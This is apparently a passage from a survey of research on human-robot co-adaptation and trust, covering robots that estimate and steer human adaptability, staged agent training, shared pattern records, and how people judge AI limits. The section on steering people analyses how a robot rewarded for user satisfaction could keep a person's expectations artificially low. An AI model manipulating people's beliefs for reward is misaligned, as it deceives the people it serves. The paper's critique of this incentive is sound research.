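RAPIDDS learns Marta's habits but has no model of how its own behaviour changes them. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017) gives robots such a model, which they use to guide people towards a better way of working.

In the main task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They first have to turn it so that HERB either faces the door or has its back to the door. HERB's sensor points forward, so the job goes better if HERB faces the door. A newcomer doesn't know this and may want to turn the table the other way. The table turns a little if the two push in the same direction, but doesn't move if they push in opposite directions.

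### When to insist

Nikolaidis calls a way of doing the whole job, such as "turn clockwise until the robot faces the door", a mode. The person works out the robot's mode from its recent actions, then either switches to it or stays with their own:

$$P(\text{switch}) = \alpha \qquad\qquad P(\text{stay}) = 1-\alpha$$

The probability α is the person's adaptability. The model assumes that people consider only the last k steps, so Nikolaidis calls it the bounded-memory adaptation model. A short memory keeps the robot's calculation manageable, but k = 1 proved too short in a pilot with 30 people. Person and robot sometimes kept changing sides, like two pedestrians who step the same way in a narrow street. If someone returned to their original choice just after the robot had tried it, the robot mistook this for adapting. This happened in 23% of cases, so the table studies used k = 3.

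The robot doesn't know α in advance, so it starts by giving equal probability to five values from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If the person refuses to switch, the average falls to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. The robot chooses its actions by solving a POMDP in which α is the hidden variable.

Suppose the team earns 20 points if the robot gets its way and 15 if the person does, and each disagreement costs 3. A robot that gives in at once earns the team 15. If it insists once and gives in after a refusal, the team can expect

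$$-3 + 20\alpha + 15(1-\alpha) = 12 + 5\alpha$$

This is more than 15 only if α is above 0.6, so a robot with an estimate of 0.5 should give in straight away. But suppose the pair have four tables to carry, and a person who switches to the robot's way keeps using it. One disagreement can then gain 20 points instead of 5, so insisting is better if α is above 0.15.

In one version of the task, Nikolaidis used the values 20 and 15 but shrank the reward by 10% per step instead of penalizing disagreements. If both positions are equally far away, insisting once then has a higher expected reward than giving in immediately when α is above one third. A robot whose estimate of α started at 0.5 would insist once and give in if the person refused.

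### Three ways for a robot to behave

Nikolaidis compared this robot with one that always insists on its own way and one that learns what the person wants by swapping roles with them for a round, a method called cross-training. The 69 participants watched videos online and clicked buttons to turn the table. To create a conflict, the researchers started the table slightly turned towards the worse position and excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's way.

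In a second study, where the robot followed people more literally, 51 people each used a joystick three times to steer a real robot arm towards one of two bottles. The researchers first asked each person which bottle they wanted, then gave the robot a higher reward for the other one.

| Task | Robot | People who did it the robot's way | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Always insists | All, since they could not finish otherwise | Lower than in the adapting robot (p = 0.048) |
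| Table | Estimates adaptability | 57% | No worse than in the cross-trained robot |
| Table | Learns by cross-training | 26% | See the row above |
| Bottles | Always insists | All, since the robot ignored their steering | Lower than in the adapting robot (p = 0.010) |
| Bottles | Estimates adaptability | 56% on the last trial | 3.9 out of 5 |
| Bottles | Always follows | 2 of 17 changed their choice at some point | Not significantly different from the adapting robot |

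The adapting robot therefore got more than half of the participants to switch, and people trusted it more than a robot that never gave in. The trust result is weaker than the switching result because it was barely significant in the table study. People in that study were also not significantly more satisfied with the adapting robot. In the bottle study, Nikolaidis reports that people with the insisting robot, unlike the other two groups, were not warned that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, so some of their distrust may have come from surprise.

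Whether the robot insists or gives in also depends on the penalty the designer sets for each step of disagreement. In the bottle task, the robot's bottle was worth 11 points and the person's 10, and the penalty was 0.32. In simulations, a robot with a smaller penalty ignored the person completely, while one with a penalty of 0.45 or more almost always gave in. Nikolaidis suggests that a robot could instead model trust as a hidden state and include it in its reward.

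### What people learn when the robot gives in

Nikolaidis expected that people who saw the robot give in would trust it more and so be more willing to adapt next time. In another online study, 43 people completed two parts, each with two trials of carrying the table. Before the second part, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability, so the robot tried to persuade them again.

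As predicted, people who had not adapted trusted the robot more after the first part, but only 13% of them switched to its way in the second. Everyone who had already adapted kept to the robot's way, and the overall share of people who adapted rose from 47% to 53%, which was not a significant change. The people who had not adapted also became more confident in their ability to do the task, probably because their own way had worked.

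The pattern partly carried over to a different task. Fifty-eight people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to move aside. Of those who had not adapted to the robot while carrying the table, 79% did not adapt in the hallway either. Of those who had adapted, only half did so again. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground".

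These people had formed a belief about how adaptable the robot was, but the robot did not model that belief. It treated α as a fixed trait of the person, although the robot's giving in had probably lowered α. This makes no difference for a single table. Over a week of chores, though, if the robot gives in on Monday, Marta is harder to persuade on Tuesday, and the calculation with four tables leaves out this effect.

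In the first part of the repeated study, people who trusted the robot more at the outset and were less sure of their own ability were more likely to adapt to it.

### Asking instead of pushing

A robot can also use speech to get the table turned. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) adds two kinds of speech to the model. The robot can give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", or say something about itself, such as "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The robot separately estimates how likely the person is to obey a command, because someone who won't yield to a push may still agree when asked.

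In an online experiment with 151 people, everyone adapted to the robot that could give commands, while 60% adapted to the silent one. Trust in the two robots was equivalent. The robot that could say it knew best got 79% to adapt, not significantly more than the silent robot, and its trust ratings were not equivalent to the silent robot's. Some people didn't believe it. One wrote, "He thinks that he knows better than me". When the researchers removed "I think" from the robot's claim, 90% adapted, but this was not a significant improvement and people still doubted the robot.

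Neither version gave the actual reason, which was that HERB could not see the door. Nikolaidis suggests testing an explanation that gives this reason. People might well have believed it, since they could check which way the robot was facing.

### Learning what the robot can do

The bounded-memory model treats adapting as copying the robot's plan, but people often respond to a robot by doing something different from what it does. If Marta sees the robot knock a bin off the table, she will move the bin next time. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this as a repeated game. The robot acts, and the person chooses the best response given what they currently believe about the robot. After seeing the result, the person learns the true outcomes of that action with probability α, but learns nothing about the robot's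 other actions. Here α measures learning, not willingness to switch.

The roles in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are reversed, because here the robot knows the true rewards and the person has to discover them. In the experiment, a person puts cups in a blue bin while the robot puts bottles in a red one. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock the blue bin off the table, or that it can't lift the far bottle when it is full of water. The team scores a point for each object that ends up in a bin:

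| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person has no reason to do anything but clear cups. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles, it fails and the team scores 0, but the person can see what went wrong. With α = 0.9, the expected score is then 3.6 in the second round and 3.96 in the third, for a total of about 7.6 over three rounds. Picking up the near bottle every time would give about 6.8, and standing still would give 6, so the robot should fail on purpose in the first round. With only two rounds, it should not, because failing first would give 3.6 and standing still would give 4.

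Nikolaidis and colleagues prove a more general rule for a robot that can tell whether the person has learned. Once the person knows the outcomes of at least one action, the robot should keep using the best action the person knows until the end. If a lesson that sacrifices more reward were worth giving, it would have been worth giving earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit from it.

They compared this robot with one that assumed people learn about all its actions from seeing any one of them. The second robot started with the near bottle because it predicted that people would learn just as much and the team would score better at first. Sixty people each played three rounds. Compared with teams using the second robot, teams using the first scored 42% more when the robot had to infer from people's actions what they had learned, and 52% more when an experimenter asked them after each round.

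The comparison robot's assumption was wrong for most people. In the version where it had to infer what they knew, six of its ten partners did not realise after the first round that the far bottle would be a problem. People also learned from a failure more slowly than the model predicted. After one failure, 73% emptied the bottle, compared with the predicted 90%, though everyone did so by the third round. The experimenter helped them by saying that the motors had exceeded their limits and explaining what torque is. At home, Marta might see only that the arm had stopped. A gesture that signals inability, like those designed for the shopping task, could give her the same information without a wasted round.

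In simulations, the benefit shrank as the team worked together for more rounds, because people eventually found out what the robot could do anyway.

### Training with partners who adapt

Both of these models require a designer to specify how people adapt. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a software agent learn this by practising with partners that adapt. When two adapting agents train together, they can develop signals that only they understand. In one comparison, agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partner but only 19% of the time with new partners.

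NestRL avoids this by training in stages:

1. The designers write several simple partners, each of which always makes the same dish.
2. A second set of agents practises with these fixed partners and learns to adapt to whichever one it meets.
3. The designers freeze the second set, and the final agent practises with them.

The final agent therefore learns how its actions change what a partner does. Its partners no longer learn, so it cannot develop a private signal with them.

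Biswas and colleagues tested the method in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking. The agent succeeded 82% of the time with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 63% when the same design had trained only with fixed partners. Five existing designs also improved with staged training, and one reached 92%. So the benefit seems to come more from the training method than from the agent's design.

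The agents took on different roles. Those trained with fixed partners learned to wait to see which recipe their partner chose. The final agent, which had practised with partners that wait, learned to choose first. When it led, its partner followed its choice of recipe 84% of the time.

In another version, each partner could make only some of the recipes. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how its partner reacted before committing. It succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for earlier methods, though the earlier methods had not received staged training in this version. Its probing was unreliable. When the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent changed to a suitable one in 61% of games, and it succeeded in only 21% of those games.

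Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five games with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest earlier method. They delivered the dish in 80% of games with NestRL and 52% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five games of a round, the success rate rose with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. The test covers only short sessions of one game, with recipes of equal value, so it shows that an agent can help a pair agree on a plan but not that it can lead someone to a better one.

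### Steering people

One objection is that the robot is steering people. That may be harmless in the table-carrying task, since both partners have the same goal of getting the table out of the room and there is a good reason for HERB's preference. But the robot did not need a good reason to change people's behaviour. In the hallway task, the researchers gave the robot whichever side conflicted with the person's choice, and in the bottle task they gave it whichever bottle the person had not chosen. About half of the participants still switched. A robot that was wrong about which way was better could presumably lead as many people to a worse one.

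How the robot changes someone's mind also matters. The robot that failed to lift a full bottle gave people a more accurate picture of its abilities and left them to decide what to do about it, whereas the one that blocked the table until people gave way showed them only that it was trying to turn the other way. Nikolaidis imagines later robots that nudge people to take breaks and sleep more. In those cases the person may disagree about the goal itself, and a robot built on the assumption that its reward is the true one cannot account for that disagreement.

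Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, a paper of ideas presented at the AAMAS conference, argue that robots should model their influence on people openly. They use a POMDP whose state has two parts, the state of the task, e, and the person's internal state, p, which includes trust, expectations and comfort. The robot can't observe p directly, but has to estimate it from signs such as posture or gaze. Its actions change both parts, and so does doing nothing, since a robot that just waits may lose someone's trust. The reward has two parts as well:

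$$R(e, p, a) = \langle\, r_{\text{task}}(e, a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e, p, a)\,\rangle$$

The first part rewards progress on the task, and the second rewards the person's satisfaction. A robot that detects Marta losing trust might therefore slow down for a while to regain it, giving up some progress on the task.

Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that can influence someone's mental state for good can use the same means for ill, a problem they call influential inseparability. They still argue for building such robots, because robots affect people's trust and expectations whether or not anyone intends it. If the model leaves out this influence, a robot may still learn to exploit people's biases to earn more reward. Including the influence as a variable in the model lets designers limit it.

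This is a good argument for measuring a robot's influence, but a weaker one for rewarding the robot for the results. If a robot's reward covers only the task, it gains from changing Marta's feelings only when this helps with the task. If the reward also includes her satisfaction, it can gain from changing them even when the task doesn't benefit. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends partly on expectations, and suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low ones. Suppose the robot can lift the big pot 80% of the time, and Marta's satisfaction is its success rate minus the rate she expected. If she expects 80%, the robot gets no reward for satisfaction, but if she expects 50%, it gets 0.3. It would then benefit from keeping her expectations too low, even though she would lift pots that it could have lifted for her. The shopping robot had the opposite incentive, because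 its reward was highest when the person's beliefs about it were accurate.

Tsoi and colleagues propose two safeguards but have built neither: a limit on how fast the robot may change someone's trust, and a term in the robot's objective that protects the person's autonomy. The limit would prevent sudden manipulation but not slow manipulation. At one percentage point a week, the robot could still lower Marta's expectations from 80% to 50% in thirty weeks. The limit could also interfere with honesty, since her trust should drop immediately if the gripper breaks. The autonomy term would need a measure of autonomy, which they do not define.

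The evidence so far comes from a small pilot. Students took turns steering a four-legged Spot robot to a goal, having been told to drive it either competently or incompetently. Others watched without knowing which instruction the driver had received. The instructions correlated at 0.69 with the observers' ratings of the robot's competence and at 0.78 with the drivers' own ratings. So people can tell from a robot's movements whether it is being driven well, which supports the assumption that its actions affect what they think of it. But because a person controlled the robot throughout, the pilot did not test whether a robot can estimate someone's trust and choose actions to change it, or whether either safeguard would restrain it.

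## Search and rescue practice: making what a team has learned explicit

Once a person and HERB have settled on a way of turning the table, the person remembers it as a habit and the robot stores it as a probability, and neither can read the other's version. In the 2025 thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, from Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, Emma van Zoelen asked whether a team learns better if it names such habits and stores them in a form both partners can use.

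Van Zoelen calls these habits collaboration patterns, which are sequences of joint or divided actions that work well enough for the pair to keep repeating them. Patterns emerge through co-adaptation, in which the partners adjust to each other over seconds to hours, often without noticing. Van Zoelen uses "co-learning" more narrowly than usual, only for cases where the partners also communicate about what worked and keep it for later. Three of the thesis's five studies cover co-adaptation alone, and the other two add a stored record.

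### A robot on a leash

In the first study, 18 students each crossed a field four times with a large, heavy robot on a leash. The pair started each trip with 60 points and lost one every second, but gained 10 for each hidden virtual object they picked up, so a detour was worthwhile if it took less than ten seconds. Only the robot knew where the objects were, and only the person could judge the route and the distance to the finish.

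This robot did not learn; an experimenter standing in plain view on the field steered it by fixed rules. The robot followed the person when the leash was tight. When the leash was slack, it kept to a planned route or went to the nearest remaining object, then headed for the finish once it had found them all. The study can therefore show how people adapt to a robot, but not how the two adapt to each other.

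Van Zoelen and colleagues identified 34 kinds of interaction in the videos. Ten were steady ways of working, such as a person rushing ahead and dragging the robot along. Seventeen were sudden changes in who led, five were gradual changes, and two were negotiations made of several short attempts. The thesis concludes that people mostly adapt through sudden changes from one steady pattern to another. The counts fit this conclusion, but they don't show how often each kind of interaction happened.

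One participant followed the robot until they were near the finish, then tugged at the leash to make it look for more objects. The robot had already found them all, so it headed for the finish whenever the leash went slack. After several tugs, the participant gave in and followed. If the robot could have told the participant that no objects were left, the tugging would probably have been unnecessary.

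Participants' ratings of how fluently the pair worked together rose significantly within three trips. People who led more tended to give slightly lower ratings. The six who led at first and then followed more scored better than the six who led almost throughout, but these groups are too small to show whether following helped.

### Clearing rubble with a robot that learns

The second study was a simulated earthquake rescue with a virtual robot that did learn. The pair had to clear rocks off a buried victim and open a path from one side. The robot could lift or break up large rocks. The person could move only small ones but was better at foreseeing which rocks would fall. Twenty-four people took part from home, and the researchers excluded two because of connection and data problems. Each person played an easier level five times and then a harder one three times. The harder level contained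 a rock that neither partner could move, and the rescue failed if it fell on the victim.

The robot chose between three ready-made approaches: picking up all the rocks, handling large rocks more passively, and breaking rocks. It divided each rescue into four phases, according to how much rubble was left. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps an expected reward for each choice in each situation, so all it could learn was twelve values, one for each approach in each phase. After each phase, it received a penalty for the time taken and for any further harm to the victim.

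All twelve numbers started at 0 and every penalty was negative, so an approach the robot had not yet tried always had a higher number than one it had. The robot therefore tried all three in the first three runs. If they scored −6, −9 and −4 in the first phase, the robot would start the fourth run with the third approach because −4 is the highest.

None of these numbers describes the person. If a partner always removes the small rocks first, the robot may learn a better value for lifting large ones because doing so then causes less harm, but it does not record that the partner's habit is the reason. Van Zoelen concludes from the studies with learning robots that an AI system does not need a formal model of its partner to adapt properly. That is plausible for a pair that repeats one task. But if someone else took over, the robot would start with values it had learned with the first person,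 and it could not use those values to help either person with a different task, such as cooking. *Human-robot Co-learning for fluent collaborations* (Van Zoelen, Van Den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) set out the original plan, which included giving the robot a model of its learning partner and testing whether this helped, but the thesis's five research questions do not include that test.

Participants rated how fluent the collaboration was after every run. The ratings fell from the first run to the second (p = 0.006) and recovered between the third and the fourth (p = 0.006), when the robot began to choose from experience. They dropped again on the harder level, and their rise by the last run was not significant (p = 0.114). The early dip and recovery may have little to do with learning as a team, because the robot's first approach was the easiest for people to work with and it then had to try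 two that were harder to understand. The researchers relied on ratings because performance was hard to compare when pairs used such different strategies and could make the task unsolvable.

Most of the adaptive behaviours in the videos and interviews, 29 of 38, were again sudden changes. The other nine were steady ways of working. Some people alternated between working and waiting for the robot. Others focused on keeping it from doing damage, or tried to communicate by moving close to it or acting out what they wanted. The researchers suggest that robots learned better when their partners adapted more. The robots' learning could also have helped their partners adapt, since a robot that has learned something useful is probably easier to adapt to.

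The third study was a pilot in which a person and a physical robot learned to hand over an object, a task that depends on subtle physical coordination. Van Zoelen set five requirements for judging whether both had really adapted: a shared goal, synchrony, interdependence, adaptability and transparency. Synchrony, for example, depended partly on whether the person or the robot was responsible for failures. The pilot was meant to explore whether a robot's physical body changes how partners adapt, but its task also differed from the one in the rescue study, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the body.

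With both learning robots, patterns emerged in the person's actions and in what the robot had learned. However, the partners often failed to keep to a pattern, and some teams performed badly as a result. Van Zoelen suspected that this was partly because the partners had no way to communicate about the patterns.

### The Collaboration Book

The thesis's remedy is the Collaboration Book, an ontology with a screen for filling it in. An ontology is a fixed vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, so both a person and a program can interpret the entries. The person enters patterns worth keeping, and the robot does its part whenever one applies. The robot cannot yet recognise patterns and propose entries itself, which the thesis leaves for future work.

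A storyboard that the researchers drew for the rescue task gives an idea of what a team might store. The robot lifts a large rock without realising that a smaller one will then drop onto the victim's head, and the person steps in to stop it. After a scare like this, a team could make the following entry, which is an invented example:

| Part of the pattern | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | A large rock lies over the victim, with small rocks resting on it |
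| What the person does | Removes the small rocks, starting from the top |
| What the robot does | Waits beside the large rock, then lifts it and puts it down away from the victim |
| When the robot may lift | No small rocks are left on the large one |
| When the pattern does not apply | The large rock cannot be moved |

The same scare would only lower one of the robot's twelve numbers, the value of one approach in one phase. The robot might then avoid lifting large rocks even when nothing was resting on them. The written entry records what made lifting dangerous and how to divide the work to remove the danger.

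In a first test, people who watched videos of a human–robot team were able to report the patterns they recognised and enter them in the book. But spotting a pattern in a video is probably easier than noticing one's own habits while working.

In the final experiment, teams with the book improved their performance more over time than teams without it, and people rated the collaboration much more positively. But the advantage in performance did not last when the task became more complex. This may be because an entry helps only when its situation comes up again, which happens less often when more things can vary.

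People also used the book to give the robot specific jobs, and the mutual adaptation seen in the other teams broke down. This makes it harder to tell why performance improved. The entries may have helped both partners remember what worked, or people may have benefited just from being able to give orders. A third group that could command the robot but not store anything would have helped tell these explanations apart. The difference matters less for Marta if she just wants the washing-up done her way. But if the robot has information she lacks, as HERB did about the door, it can't contribute that information through a book that only she writes in.

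### Agreeing on who is good at what

In *Interaction of Thoughts*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a system in which both partners contribute to the record. The record stores capabilities instead of whole patterns. Each entry lists a team member, a scenario and that member's accuracy in it. For example, the AI might correctly label 88.2% of images that have been rotated and reduced to their edges. To keep the record short, the system lists only scenarios in which the AI does worse than the person and the person should take over.

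The person and the AI each draw up such a list, and a fixed rule merges them. In the paper's driving example, a scene can be dark, partly blocked by an obstacle, or blurred, and a 1 marks each condition that applies. Suppose the person believes they should take over when it is dark and the view is blocked, while the AI's statistics favour handing over when it is dark and blurred. One rule keeps only the conditions that both lists contain:

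$$[1,1,0] \wedge [1,0,1] = [1,0,0]$$

The person then takes every dark scene, although neither partner had claimed that darkness alone was a problem. The other rule combines the conditions from both lists only if one partner's conditions include all of the other's. Otherwise it uses the person's version, so in this example the AI's view would have no effect. He and colleagues call the merging "negotiation", but the partners do not exchange reasons. The person can revise their own list after every 30 images.

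Forty students tested the system by sorting altered images into 20 categories. They first labelled 120 images alone and then saw the correct answers. They labelled another 180 with the AI's suggestions and a list they had written alone, and a final 180 with the AI's suggestions and the merged list. A warning sign appeared on any image that matched the current list, to suggest that the student not trust the AI on it. For the last 30 images in each AI-assisted set, students saw only the images that matched the list, and the AI labelled the rest.

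Accuracy was higher with the merged list than with the person's own (p < 0.05). People also needed nearly 25% less time per image than when they had the AI's suggestions but no list, even counting the time they spent revising the list. The AI was very weak on images that combined a silhouette, a foreign texture and a rotation. People did worse on these with its suggestions than alone, but the lists made up much of the loss. Participants were more confident in the merged assignments than in their own (4.97 against 4.33 out of 7, p = 0.023).

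All participants used the merged list last, after labelling 300 images. He and colleagues report that practice made no difference in a pilot study, but no group used the lists in the opposite order, so some of the improvement could still come from practice. The researchers had also taught everyone the seven image conditions in advance, so the person and the AI began with a common vocabulary, whereas Marta and her robot would have to build one.

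In the merged-list group, the lists came closest to the best possible assignment when the system kept only the shared conditions and the AI could name combinations, such as "silhouette and texture", instead of one condition at a time. Each version had only ten users, so this result is tentative.

### A written record or a number inside the robot

In the tidying example, after Marta's knee had healed, the robot needed 21 more jobs to accept that she could carry boxes again. If its belief that she couldn't had been written as a line in a book, she could have seen it and deleted it in a few seconds. She could not see it when it was stored as a number inside the robot.

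A rule written in the book stays until someone changes it, even when new evidence would eventually have shifted a running estimate. If Marta never opens the book, the robot might carry her boxes for years. A simple rule also doesn't record how certain it is, or whether it is based on one bad day or fifty. A person who corrects a record can also make it worse. In the image task, both merging rules favoured the person's opinion when the lists had nothing in common, even though the AI had statistics to support its own.

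Lindley and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in office work with AI agents. A written description of what each team member can do makes it easy to assign work, but it can go out of date. Capabilities that partners learn through working together stay closer to actual performance but may be hard for others to see. The researchers place the image-labelling system in the second group, but it only partly fits there because its users could read the current list above every image. A newcomer could not tell from the list why an entry had been added.

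In the researchers' own repository, agents consulted the written goals first, even though these could be out of date and newer thinking might be in one of the 186 meeting transcripts. In a scientific team, an agent asked its human colleagues questions before it wrote a plan, and three people gave different answers to the same question. Writing the plan exposed a disagreement that the team could then settle. But much of the discussion that settled such disagreements was never recorded, so the agents received the decisions without the reasons.

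Lindley and colleagues therefore propose that a team should keep track of each entry's status as well as its content, including whether it is still current, whether it held up when the team used it, and whether everyone accepts it. They also propose checking entries at "consequential moments", when an entry's status is uncertain and a mistake in acting on it would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Marta's robot could fetch a sponge without asking, but it should ask before carrying a full pot along a route they agreed on before she moved the furniture.

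The stale goals and missing reasons were observed in real teams, but the status labels, the value of checks at consequential moments, and the extension to a household robot are theoretical. Written context may not always help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents files of background information raised the cost of running them and did not generally make them more successful. Frequent checks also interrupt people. A useful test would be to give two groups of teams the same record, change the task partway through, and have the system ask only one group whether the old entries still apply.

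## How people judge an agent's limits on new tasks and after software updates

Marta's memory of what the robot can do is also a record, and it has gaps. She may have watched the robot wash plates for months and still have to guess whether it can clean a window. Her memory can also go out of date. If the manufacturer installs new software, some of what she learned about how the robot washes plates may no longer be true.

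### Trusting a robot with a new task

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) found that people form opinions about how well a robot will do tasks they have never seen it do, and that these opinions follow a pattern. Lee and colleagues had designed their shopping robot on the assumption that people keep a separate count of its successes with each item. Someone who only kept such counts would have no opinion about an item they had never seen the robot handle. Trust in the 2018 study means confidence in the robot's ability, unlike the trust that the University of Michigan's adviser gained by adopting a player's priorities.

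Thirty-two participants watched a Fetch robot in a lab set up like a studio flat. Each person first sorted twelve chores by type (moving objects or moving around the room) and by difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of them. Next, they watched it attempt two other chores that matched each other in type and difficulty. The robot either succeeded at both or failed at both. Participants then rated their trust in it on the original three chores again. The researchers ran the same experiment with a self-driving car in virtual reality.

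After the demonstrations, people's trust in the robot to do a chore they had not watched differed from their trust in it to do the watched chore by an average of 0.28 points when the chores were of the same type and 1.78 points when they were not. The demonstrations also changed ratings more for chores of the same type, though ratings for the other type shifted a little. One participant who had seen the robot move a soda bottle trusted it with a can of crisps because the shapes were similar.

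After people saw a success, their confidence carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, people who saw the car succeed at a hard task rated an easier one within 1.25 points of it. When they saw it succeed at an easy task, the gap to a harder one was 2.43 points. The household experiment showed the same pattern, although the paper's text assigns its two averages to the wrong tasks. After failures, doubt seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

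Scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in tasks like the ones people had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type. So when a study measures trust with a single questionnaire at the end, the score may mostly reflect people's trust in the task they have just seen.

### A model of how trust spreads

Soh and colleagues modelled trust as a function that gives a separate value for each task. Their Bayesian version places every task at a point in a space and computes how similar two tasks are from the distance d between them:

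$$k(x, x') = \exp\big(-d(x, x')^2\big)$$

Suppose "pick up a plastic cup" is a distance of 0.5 from "pick up a glass" and 1.5 from "go to the cellar door". Its similarities to those tasks are 0.78 and 0.11. If a success with the plastic cup raises Marta's underlying score for that task by 1, the model raises her score for the glass by 0.78 and for the cellar door by 0.11. A curve then converts each score into a level of trust between 0 and 1.

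The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so similarity alone cannot explain why trust gained from a success carries over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. The researchers therefore gave the model some invented past experience, fitted to other participants' ratings, so that it predicts lower trust on certain tasks from the start. They also built a neural network that learns from data how trust changes, and a hybrid model that adds a learned correction to the Bayesian update.

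They tested the models on people and on tasks left out of the training data. The table shows the average error in predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household, new people | Household, new tasks | Driving, new people | Driving, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.284 |
| One changing level of trust for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.195 | 0.208 | 0.222 |
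| Bayesian, with initial doubts | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.163 |

The hybrid had the lowest error throughout, but much of the improvement came from letting trust change. For new people in the household experiment, letting trust change cut the error by 0.067. Distinguishing between tasks cut it by another 0.024, which is about a seventh of a point on the original scale. Distinguishing between tasks helped more when the task was new, which is the case that matters for a robot with many jobs.

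The models compared tasks using only the words in their descriptions. After a robot had steered round obstacles, one model predicted a trust level of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". A person would also use what they know about the moon. Each participant saw only two demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how trust spreads between tasks after months of mixed results.

### When similar tasks mislead

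Soh and colleagues measured people's expectations but didn't test whether they were correct. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing their accuracy, using recordings of real robots, most of which ran on general-purpose models meant to handle many tasks.

After exclusions, 101 people judged 16 tasks online, such as moving a pot from a sink to a stove. For each task they saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task. They said how confident they were that the robot would succeed, then watched it succeed or fail. The researchers picked each outcome at random, weighted by the robot's real success rate.

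Of the participants, 84% agreed that a robot's success rate on a similar task was useful. But only the estimate for the requested task made their predictions significantly more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as predicting failure. On the other hand, the "estimates" were measured success rates, which would be more accurate than a robot's own estimates.

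One of the study's examples shows that a robot's record on a similar task can be misleading. The robot succeeded 80% of the time on a task similar to putting a bottle of tea in a refrigerator door, but only 20% of the time on the tea task itself. Three members of the lab had matched the tasks by the skills they required. People seem to expect a robot to do about equally well on similar tasks, as Soh and colleagues found, but a robot may not be consistent enough to justify this. Nineteen participants said they used the robot's record on the related task only to the extent that the two tasks seemed alike.

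### Learning where an adviser goes wrong

A machine can be reliable in some cases of a task and not in others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn this through an online game. In the game, an AI adviser called Marvin says whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The player can accept Marvin's answer, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or press a button that always finds the correct answer but earns nothing.

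The program assigns defects at random, so nobody can learn to spot them. All a player can learn is where Marvin errs. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting everything earns

$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0 \text{ cents per object}$$

on average, the same as checking everything. A player who knows exactly when to check earns 3.2 cents.

Players improved over the rounds. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After some losses, one player learned to check small red circles. The player then lost money on small blue ones and learned to check those separately. The player settled on the rule that covered both colors only after another loss on a red circle.

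Teams scored higher when the errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, because more rules were then possible. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition but discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam. Some of those workers may have been trying and failing to learn, so the game was probably harder than the published results suggest.

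The effect of random errors depended on which objects Marvin got wrong. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never about the others, players still improved with time. But when Marvin was wrong about 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, players chose correctly only about half the time and barely improved. One reason may be that they had less to gain, since accepting an object outside the rule now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 before. Marta would have the same kind of difficulty with a robot that drops mostly wet glasses but occasionally a dry one.

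### Beliefs that do not seem to move

A more recent study, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), shows how hard this learning is to observe. It reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people had an AI's help with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, people learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. The reported belief did not change in 67.3% of 7,200 trials.

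People who leave their report unchanged may still be learning. The researchers compare people with a counting rule like the shopping robot's, in which the starting belief is worth a certain number of observations. If someone starts at 70% and treats that as worth ten observations, one correct answer raises their belief by less than 3 percentage points, so if they report in steps of five, they would leave the slider where it was. One wrong answer lowers the belief by about 6 points, which is more likely to show. In the data, too, people were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

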